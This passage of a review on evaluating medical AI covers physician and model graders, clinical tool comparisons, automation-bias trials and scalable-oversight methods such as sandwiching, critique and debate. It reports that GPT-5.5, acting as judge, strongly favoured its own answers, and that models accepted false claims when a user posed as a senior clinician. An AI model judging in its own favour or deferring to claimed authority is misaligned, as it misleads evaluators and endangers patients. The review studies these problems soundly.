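| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7 | −21 | +16 | −39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | −26 | +18 | −37 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2 | −23 | +29 | −41 |

Longer answers did better on completeness, which is reasonable because they have more room to be complete. But each system also did 19 to 32 points better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, which is harder to justify because every added sentence is another chance to be wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last overall, probably in part because of its brevity.

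These figures don't prove that length itself swayed the physicians. A system may write more on questions it can answer well, so its longer answers may actually be better. A direct test would be to lengthen an answer without adding medical content and have physicians rate both versions. Length doesn't explain why OpenEvidence came first, since it was ahead even when its answers were shorter.

In the main part of the study, physicians saw only the text of each answer, without its citations. They still judged OpenEvidence's sources to be more authoritative, with a win difference of 39 points, its largest on any question. They must have relied on the text, for example on whether an answer named a guideline, so they were rating how authoritative the answers sounded. When other physicians saw the citations too, the difference rose to 59 points, so OpenEvidence may well have had the better sources.

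### Model judges compared with physicians

Grading by physicians is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use language models to grade answers instead. Buckley and colleagues tested how closely the models' grades match physicians' grades, using a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave, in seven earlier studies, to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models.

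Three leading models graded these answers with the published rubrics. The table shows how often each judge's score differed from the physicians' by at most one point on the Bond scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other scales. The last column shows PrecepTron, a judge that the researchers trained.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
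|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicopathologic conferences | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Management cases | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |

The three leading models differed most as graders on the diagnostic cases. Gemini gave an average score of 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Changing the grader could therefore move the average score by 17 points for the same answers and rubric.

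A fixed correction would not solve this, because a judge can score lower than physicians on one task and higher on another. The average score Claude gave was 17 points below the physicians' average on the conferences and four points above it on the emergency patients.

A judge that is equally harsh on every answer can still rank systems correctly, but its scores are not comparable with physicians' scores from an earlier study. On the diagnostic cases, GPT-4 led physicians without AI by 18 points when physicians graded both. If GPT-5 had graded only GPT-4's answers, and scored them 15 points lower than physicians did, the lead would have shrunk to three points.

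PrecepTron is built on Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run on a single powerful graphics card, so patient records can stay in the building. The researchers added a small number of adjustable weights and trained them on physicians' scores, leaving the original weights unchanged. Each task had two to 46 training cases, and the model was tested on different ones. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points. On the diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers to only two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%.

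Physicians give many more high scores than low ones, so a judge can often match them by learning to give high scores. The researchers therefore repeated the rarer low and middling scores during training. Without this step, agreement on the consultation notes hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51. Both measures matter because they can move in opposite directions. On the emergency cases, training raised agreement but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, even with the repeated scores.

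Giving the untrained model examples of graded answers in its prompt was less reliable. Five examples helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%. An automatic search for a better prompt lowered agreement on the management cases from 72% to 63%.

### What agreement with physicians leaves open

PrecepTron agrees with physicians at least as well as they agree with each other on three of the five tasks, but the comparison slightly favours PrecepTron. Where several physicians scored an answer, the researchers compared PrecepTron's score with the physicians' agreed or average score. They compared each physician's score with that of another individual physician, which contains more random error.

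Suppose each physician's score differs from a common standard by a random error of typically one point. Two physicians' scores would then typically differ by about 1.4 points, while the score of another, equally reliable grader would differ from their average by only about 1.2 points. A grader compared with the physicians' average can therefore appear to agree with them more closely than they agree with each other, without being a better grader.

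PrecepTron also regraded the answers from five published studies, excluding cases it was trained on, and reproduced their main findings, including the rise in accuracy between triage and admission in the emergency study. Other researchers can therefore grade a new model by an old study's standard without reassembling that study's panel of graders.

But much of PrecepTron's training material came from those same five studies. The test shows that a judge trained on some of a panel's scores can predict the rest, which is good evidence that the panel's standard was consistent but no evidence that it was correct.

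In the case of the woman on warfarin who hit her head, every physician on a panel might overlook the danger of her new antibiotic and give full marks to answers that don't mention it. A language model trained on their scores to grade answers would do the same. It would agree perfectly with the panel and repeat the oversight in every study that used it, possibly across thousands of answers. A new panel of physicians might include someone who notices the interaction.

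Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of its physician panel. They suggest that the physicians' leniency may explain why PrecepTron gave full marks to the wrong diagnoses for a racing heart. That error was found because the case had a confirmed diagnosis. The same leniency would be much harder to detect on a management question.

Researchers can test whether a judge is right only if they have answers whose quality they know independently of the panel. They could plant errors in answers, as Farrow and colleagues did, and count how many the judge penalises. Buckley and colleagues also suggest training one judge on generalists' scores and another on specialists' scores. If the two judges rank the models differently, the published ranking depends on who sat on the panel, but the difference would not show which panel was right.

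### Juries of models

Some researchers combine several model judges into a jury. Averaging their scores cancels mistakes that differ between judges but keeps those they share. The average can also be worse than the best judge alone. On the diagnostic cases in GRAND-ROUNDS, the average of the three leading models matched the physicians on 44% of answers, while Gemini alone matched them on 68%. The other two judges were too harsh, which lowered the average score.

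Feng and colleagues describe a debate over whether a model judge or a jury can replace experts, citing MedHELM, a broad set of medical tasks for language models, among other work. They ran their own test by having the three general models compare the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians had, but ordered the other systems differently.

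The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Its average over the five questions was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. The jury of all three scored −0.07, worse than either Gemini or Claude. These values are coarse because, with only four systems, reversing the order of one pair changes tau on a question by a third.

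GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, although the physicians had ranked them last. Buckley and colleagues tested three leading models for the same bias and found no systematic sign of it. Their judges had detailed rubrics and, for the conferences, the confirmed diagnosis, so their grades depended less on preference. The two studies also used different versions of the models, so the rubrics may not fully explain the different results.

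A jury can also use the median rating, which one extreme juror cannot move far. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five smaller models rate 2,849 answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm. The harshest juror, Gemma 3, averaged 0.158. The most lenient, Ministral, which had also written all of the answers, averaged 0.072. The jurors' ratings correlated only modestly (0.23 to 0.53).

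The researchers call an answer critical if the jury's median rating for any kind of harm reaches 0.4. Ministral separates critical answers from harmless ones better than any other juror, but its rating also equals the median most often. Because the jury's own ratings determine which answers are critical, this comparison measures how closely each juror agrees with the jury, and a harm that most jurors miss does not count against any of them.

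### General models against clinical tools

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether general models or tools built for medicine give doctors better answers. In June, Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. Wu and colleagues, who built NOHARM, found that four clinical tools outperformed the best general models. Feng and colleagues later found that OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, also outperformed general models.

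Vishwanath and colleagues compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the results on two public benchmarks. On licensing exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77% and 88%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

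In the third test, physicians graded answers to real questions. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the journal's reviews and the authors' replies, the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 4. The clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate averaged 3.24 and 3.17, slightly below Google's search summaries at 3.27. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

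The three studies with real clinical material differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues, physician-graded test | Wu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that clinicians asked NYU Langone's in-house version of GPT | 100 consultations from primary care doctors to specialists, plus altered versions | 620 that physicians asked OpenEvidence |
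| Graders | 12 physicians, three per answer | A model judge, using specialists' ratings of possible actions | 149 physicians matched by specialty |
| Grading method | Each answer alone, on four qualities | Benefit and harm of the recommended actions | Two answers side by side, on five qualities |
| Access to clinical tools | By hand, in a web browser | Mostly automatic, through a programming interface | Automatic, through a programming interface |
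| Date | First submitted in December 2025, revised with newer models | May and June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Ahead | General models | Clinical tools | OpenEvidence |

The choice of questions may explain some of the conflict between the results, but not all of it. General models did better on questions that clinicians had asked a version of GPT, and OpenEvidence did better on questions that they had asked OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians use the two kinds of tool for different purposes. But the results also conflict on questions from the same benchmark. On 187 HealthBench questions, the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of 14 points for accuracy. In the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, OpenEvidence was at least 14 points behind every general model on HealthBench.

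Vishwanath and colleagues graded HealthBench with a jury of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models they were testing. The jury applied HealthBench's rubrics, whereas Feng and colleagues' physicians chose the answer they preferred. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski relays OpenEvidence's complaint that it scored 20% worse on one item for leaving out a particular email header. The example shows how a clinical tool can lose marks under a rubric for the format of its answer, though one example doesn't explain a gap of that size.

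In the physician-graded test, the preference for general models may also owe a good deal to how clearly their answers read, which helps a busy doctor but doesn't make the answers correct. OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity. If its overall score is the plain average of the four qualities, it averaged 3.37 on the other three (correctness, completeness and safety). Reviewers found no significant difference between the systems in harmful or invented content.

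How the tools were accessed could also explain part of the gap. A reviewer objected that Vishwanath and colleagues had used the clinical tools through a browser and the general models through programming interfaces. The team replied that the clinical tools offered no such interface. Wu and colleagues tested about a tenth of their cases by hand, and the results were worse than in automatic testing for every product tested both ways. They caution that the two sets of tests were run at different times.

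In NOHARM, the clinical tools as a group outperformed the general models under every prompt. Prompts that encouraged complete advice narrowed the gap by improving the general models and making the clinical tools worse. NOHARM's scoring also penalises answers that omit important actions, so it measures something different from a physician's overall impression.

The studies also tested the products at different times, and all of the products changed between late 2025 and June 2026. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced their general models with newer versions during peer review. Feng and colleagues tested even newer versions of GPT and Claude but the same Gemini 3.1 Pro, which finished behind OpenEvidence in their study and ahead of it in the Vishwanath study.

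### The dispute over the *Nature Medicine* study

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology. The company alleged serious flaws in the method and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, said his team stands by its results and disclosed its interests as the journal and the team's institution require. Kucharski notes that outsiders cannot check the claims about private events.

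The published reviews support some of the criticism of the method. The original submission used only the two public benchmarks, whose questions the general models may have seen in training. OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only judge on it, and an OpenAI model was among the leaders. One reviewer called this "unavoidable epistemic circularity". The authors responded by adding the jury and the physician-graded test. The reviewer considered the jury an improvement but still partly circular, and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence.

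Those ratings are also the part that two outside researchers interviewed by Spichak found most convincing. One was Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM. The other, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, said general models would have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. Kucharski adds that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination, the kind of benchmark it now criticised.

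The study that favours OpenEvidence has its own conflict of interest. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the study's authors works for the company and they fixed their analysis in advance. Of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed, only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account favoured its answers on accuracy by a win difference of 23 points. The difference was 34 points among those who already had an account, perhaps because they were familiar with the product.

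Feng and colleagues have published all of their questions, answers and ratings, while Vishwanath and colleagues released their scoring guide and only a sample of their real questions. Other researchers could therefore have new physicians grade Feng and colleagues' answers using the Vishwanath guide. If the general models scored higher than OpenEvidence, the grading would explain much of the conflict between the two studies. If OpenEvidence still led, the more likely causes would be differences in the questions, the product versions or how the studies accessed the tools.

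## Checking answers that a physician cannot judge unaided

A physician grading without a reference answer can penalise only the errors they notice, and how many they notice depends a good deal on what they already know about the case.

Draft clinical notes are relatively easy to check because a clinician who saw the patient can compare the draft with their memory of the visit. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the review warns that omissions are hard to spot. Checking also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, much longer than many graders in Feng and colleagues' study spent on two answers.

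Advice about an unfamiliar patient is harder to check, because the physician has no memory of the visit to compare it with.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half were given the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them, and half were given a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians scored the answers against a rubric without knowing which group each answer came from.

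| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The errors probably did more harm than these averages show, because three of the six cases were the same for both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three, and all six cases were equally hard, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the altered cases.

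The trial measures the harm errors do, not how often physicians detect them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some correct diagnoses in the altered cases may have come from physicians who never saw the error.

Wrong suggestions can mislead even experts who can find the right answer themselves, so a grader who could answer a question correctly may still accept a wrong answer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced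 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment.

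Benchmark makers could ask graders to write down their own answer before grading the model's. This would help on questions the graders can answer, but it might make grading less accurate on harder ones, because a grader who has just committed to a wrong answer may be less willing to accept an unfamiliar correct one.

In all of these experiments, clinicians solved cases with a model's advice. A grader whose only job is to find faults would probably catch more errors, but might also reject more correct answers. A test of any method for helping graders has to count both the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject.

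### Sandwiching

To count graders' mistakes, researchers need answers whose quality they know and the graders don't. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this in her 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. In one of her examples, a language model may have more medical knowledge than the people who rate its advice, and they need a way to get the best advice it can give instead of the advice that sounds best to them.

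Her proposal, known as sandwiching, uses a model that is more able than one group of people and less able than another. The less able group supervises the model using the method the researchers want to test. The more able group takes no part until the end, when the researchers use its judgments to measure how well the supervision worked.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions from many fields, and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read. They could chat with a language model that they knew to be unreliable, and with its help they outscored both the model alone and people working without it.

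A medical version could have four steps:

1. Researchers collect a model's answers to cases that have a confirmed diagnosis. For management questions, they ask specialists to judge the answers.
2. Generalists, who see neither the diagnosis nor the specialists' judgments, accept or reject each answer unaided.
3. Other generalists do the same with the help under test.
4. The researchers compare both sets of verdicts with what they withheld.

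Help for graders can be scored by how much it raises *s* − *f*, the factor by which an unreliable grader shrinks the gap between two models. Suppose unaided generalists accept 85% of the correct answers (*s*) and 60% of the wrong ones (*f*). The factor is 0.25, so a ten-point gap appears as 2.5 points. If help cuts the wrong answers they accept to 30% and changes nothing else, the gap appears as 5.5 points. Help that only makes graders more suspicious lowers both *s* and *f*, so it may not raise the factor.

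If a method works for generalists, benchmark makers could give it to specialists who are grading a model that knows more than they do. However, the experiment with generalists can't test whether the method also works for specialists. A generalist often lacks a fact that any specialist knows and a textbook contains, but a specialist may face a claim that no textbook covers, so the same help could fail. Confirmed diagnoses reduce this problem because they can expose specialists' errors too, so researchers can run the experiment with specialists as the less able group.

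The table below lists the main kinds of help, as well as consistency checks, which test a model without the grader needing to know the answer.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | An answer and a set of sources | Claims, each with a passage for or against it | Physicians, on questions about skin disease |
| Critique | A case and an answer | A list of suspected faults, with reasons | Physicians, with a score in place of reasons; programmers, with written critiques |
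| Debate | A question and two rival answers | Arguments for each side | Members of the public, and people answering questions about stories |
| Consistency check | Several versions of one case | Whether the advice changed | Models only, on changes that specialists chose |

### Splitting an answer into claims

A page of medical advice is hard to judge as a whole, but many of its claims are easy to look up. In claim checking, a program splits the answer into single claims and searches for a passage that supports or contradicts each one. For example, the earlier reply to the woman on warfarin recommended two grams of paracetamol four times a day. The program would check that dose as a separate claim and find a drug reference that contradicts it, which a physician could confirm in seconds.

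Claims about a patient can be checked against the medical record, and *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for model-written clinical text. In *MedVAL* (2025), physicians similarly compare a model's text with the text it was based on. They list errors by type, such as a fabricated claim or a misidentified detail, and ignore any that would not affect understanding, decisions or safety. But the record can also be wrong. *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark of errors in clinical notes, cites a US survey in which one in five patients who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who reported one considered it serious.

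Physicians can check medical claims against guidelines, textbooks and studies. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well physicians use such sources. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers of an AI system, CORA, and the passages it cited. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model (here Llama 4 Scout) replies. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, participants could change their own.

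The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the rise may have come from a second look at the questions, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The study can also serve as a sandwiching experiment, because the questions had an answer key. CORA's accuracy, calculated from the reported counts, was 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers. Even with the passages, they did not correct CORA often enough to outperform it, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants did outperform their model.

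The study also shows how well passages separate right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. The percentages that Chanda and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most physicians found a supporting passage | 143 | 11 |
| Most physicians found none | 25 | 13 |

A grader who accepted only the supported answers would accept 85% of the correct ones and 46% of the wrong ones. The factor *s* − *f* is then 0.39, so a ten-point gap between two models would appear as about four points. The 46% comes from only 24 wrong answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 65%.

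Passages had their worst effect when a physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who found no support for CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a passage supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, some may have doubted their own answer first and then read the passage generously. Still, a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such systems should show whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject.

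A cited source can also be fabricated. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written abstracts of made-up research convinced doctors to act on them. A claim checker should therefore confirm that a cited study exists before anyone reads it.

Some errors are not in any single claim. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared physicians with models at detecting errors in notes. The physicians consistently caught subtle causal inconsistencies that the models often overlooked, such as a treatment plan that did not fit earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. Someone checking one sentence at a time could easily miss this mismatch, because the measurements might be correct and the plan reasonable for another patient. The models included o1-mini and GPT-4.1, so current ones may do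 better.

Omissions are harder for a model judge to detect than wrong statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured how well a model judge separates faulty clinical texts from sound ones. The score is the probability that the judge rates a random faulty text as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. For wrong statements in texts from *MEDEC*, the judge scored 0.811, flagging 51.3% of the faulty texts and 10% of the sound ones. For omissions from notes, it scored 0.575, flagging 8.3% of the faulty notes and 6.5% of the sound ones. The two tests used different texts, but a judge that flags faulty notes barely more often than sound ones is of little use to a grader.

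Reversing the check could help with a clinical note. A program would list the facts in the visit transcript and look for each one in the note. For advice, no document contains everything a particular patient should hear. The nearest equivalent is a list of actions like NOHARM's, which again depends on experts.

Claims that go beyond published knowledge are also hard to check, because a checker will find no support for them whether they are true or false. This may have affected Farrow and colleagues' web searches, which often flagged the original wording of answers. A grader who treated every unsupported claim as wrong would penalise a model for correct claims that are not yet in the sources.

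### A second model's critique

A critique can help physicians spot omissions. The second model takes the case and the answer and lists possible faults, with reasons. For the woman on warfarin, the list might include the interaction with her antibiotic and the missing clotting test. A physician who had thought of neither then only has to check those points instead of working out what is missing.

The closest test with physicians gave them a score without written reasons. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of 72 physicians, all trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the recommendation's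 accuracy, which averaged ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial is good evidence that physicians will act on a warning. It can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped more, since the same physicians saw both. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect, because the researchers inserted them and the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. If all the models had shared a mistake, the light would have been green, and the physicians might have trusted the mistake more than they would have without the light.

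Wu and colleagues tested whether models can correct each other on the NOHARM consultations. A model either revised its own answer, revised another model's answer, or combined several independent answers. The results depended mostly on the strength of the model that went last, and a poorly chosen team could do worse than a single model. Answers scored 2.6 points higher when a different model reviewed them than when a model reviewed its own. Teams with models from different companies also did better than single-company teams whose models reviewed themselves, which suggests that models from different companies make only some of the same mistakes.

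In this experiment, the reviewing model rewrote the answer, so no physician read a critique. The rewrite was scored with the same rubrics. The experiment therefore shows that a second model can add actions the specialists wanted and the first model left out, but not that it can find errors the specialists would have missed.

Models that review answers can also accept false claims. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* reports on a study that exposed 20 language models to false medical claims. The models accepted about 32% of the claims overall, almost 47% when the claim was a fabricated recommendation in a real hospital discharge note, and 9% when it was a health myth from Reddit. The claims also differed between the two settings, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. A reviewing model that accepts a false statement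 in a patient's notes will approve an answer that repeats it.

A convincing but mistaken critique could turn a grader against a correct answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Critiques may have the same effect, since they are also fluent explanations. Researchers who test critiques should therefore include critiques of correct answers and count how many of those answers physicians then reject.

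Outside medicine, the evidence for written critiques is stronger. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those written by people in 63% of comparisons. People working with the model also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. But many medical claims can't be tested as quickly as a suspected bug, which a programmer can often check by running the code.

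### A debate between two models

In a debate, two models defend rival answers and attack each other's arguments, and the grader picks a winner. The grader therefore hears both sides, instead of the one side a single critique gives. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that honest arguments would tend to win even when the judge knows less than the debaters.

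For the man with Loeys-Dietz syndrome, one model could argue for replacing the whole arch of the aorta to reduce the risk of later tears, while the other argues for replacing only the torn section to avoid the dangers of a longer operation. An emergency physician would learn more about what the choice depends on than from a single confident recommendation. But if the models end up disagreeing over how to read two small studies of such patients, the physician again has to judge a question that requires a heart surgeon's expertise. The better debater may also win whichever side it takes, and picking a winner doesn't help if both answers are wrong.

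*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on a health topic, in which members of the public assessed disputed factual claims about COVID-19. They judged more accurately after a debate between two models than after a discussion with a single model. However, they knew less than a physician would, and the researchers could look up whether the claims were true.

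Debate's best-known success is on reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

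The judges in that experiment lacked information but had the skill they needed to use it, since a genuine sentence from a story can settle what a character did. Physicians who read a genuine sentence from a guideline still have to decide whether it applies to the patient, and in Chanda and colleagues' study they often accepted a passage that supported the wrong answer. A medical test of debate could use the same cases and give one group of generalists the passages and another group a debate about them. Comparing their answers with confirmed diagnoses would show which group accepted fewer wrong answers.

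### Consistency checks

A grader can detect some errors without a reference answer. If the woman on warfarin had slipped in her bathroom instead of her kitchen, the advice should be the same, because the room doesn't affect her risk of bleeding. If a model sends her to an emergency department today in one version and tells her to wait until tomorrow in the other, at least one reply is wrong, even if the grader can't tell which.

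With more versions, the check gives a minimum error rate. Suppose a model answers 11 versions of the case, with eight replies that say today and three that say tomorrow. If today is right, three replies are wrong, and if tomorrow is right, eight are. In general, when only one answer can be right:

share of wrong replies ≥ 1 − share of the most common reply

Here the minimum is 3/11, or 27%. The formula doesn't apply when two treatments are equally good, because a model may then recommend either without making an error.

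NOHARM includes 1,000 altered cases of this kind. For each of its 100 consultations, a language model wrote 20 possible changes, such as an addition to the patient's medical history. Specialists picked ten that would make the case read differently without affecting their recommendations. Because the original ratings of each action still apply, Wu and colleagues could score the replies to the altered cases instead of only comparing them with each other.

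Every model did worse under these changes, and the clinical tools declined less than the general models. But the researchers plot the worst score against the number of altered versions, and the worst score cannot rise as versions are added. Language models often give different replies to the same text. If a model omits an essential instruction in 5% of its replies and the changes have no effect, the chance that at least one of 11 replies omits it is still 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%.

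Running the unaltered case 11 times would show how much of the decline is due to chance. Random variation and distraction by irrelevant details are both bad for patients, but the remedies differ. A model whose answers vary at random might improve if it answered several times and combined the replies, while a distracted model would need better training or a cleaner summary of the case. Without the repeated runs, the clinical tools' smaller decline could mean that they resist distraction or that their replies vary less.

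A physician can also change the wording of the question. In the study that The Straits Times describes, models were more likely to accept a false claim when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed it. A treatment's safety does not depend on who asks about it, so a physician could recognise this fault without knowing anything about the treatment.

Changes to the medical content still depend on expert knowledge. Specialists who don't know that co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect might add the antibiotic to the woman's history as a harmless detail. A model that then recommended an urgent clotting test would seem inconsistent, although it was the only one to account for the interaction. Benchmark makers can avoid this by changing only the presentation, for example by reordering sentences or converting a laboratory value to another unit. If they do change the content and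 the strongest models respond differently, benchmark makers can look up the added detail before counting the difference as a fault.

A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. A model that always misses the interaction will give the same incomplete advice in all 11 versions. A program that sent every patient to an emergency department would be perfectly consistent but almost useless. Developers could also train a model to repeat its first answer however the question is worded, which would improve its consistency without correcting any errors.

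Changing facts that should affect the advice can expose such a program. If the woman had never taken warfarin and had fallen a month ago without any symptoms since, the advice should be less urgent. Physicians can often predict the direction of a change when they can't determine the exact answer. They may not know the best dose of a drug that the kidneys remove, but they know that the dose should not rise as the patient's kidney function declines. If a model raises it, they can recognise the error even when the model is generally more accurate about the drug than they are.

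## Patient outcomes as the test

Patient outcomes can show whether a model's advice is good, while consistency checks can only expose some errors. The person counting outcomes doesn't need to know the right treatment. If thousands of patients treated with a model's help have fewer deaths and hospital admissions than thousands of similar patients treated without it, the help probably worked, even if no physician can explain why.

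A single patient's outcome is weak evidence, though. Suppose a model wrongly tells the woman on warfarin to stay home after hitting her head. She may have no bleeding and recover, which makes the bad advice look harmless. Another model might correctly tell her to go to an emergency department, but if she waits until morning and is harmed, the outcome counts against good advice. In either case, no one can observe what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

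A randomized trial solves the last problem for groups of patients. It assigns the model's help at random, so large groups should be alike in other ways. But some patients recover despite bad advice, and others never follow good advice. Both make the groups' results more similar, so a trial needs many patients to detect a real improvement.

### The trial in Kenyan primary care

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports such a trial from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial randomly assigned 52 of them to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Both groups used the same electronic record. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes during the visit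 and showed a green, yellow or red light with advice, which the officer could ignore.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants, who did not know which group a patient was in, telephoned after three and 14 days. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event, also without knowing the group. The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

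| Result | Odds ratio, with the tool against without | 95% confidence interval | Better for the tool if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating for the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 | above 1 |
| Higher rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 | above 1 |
| Higher rating for completeness of the note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 | above 1 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 | above 1 |
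| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 | below 1 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 | below 1 |

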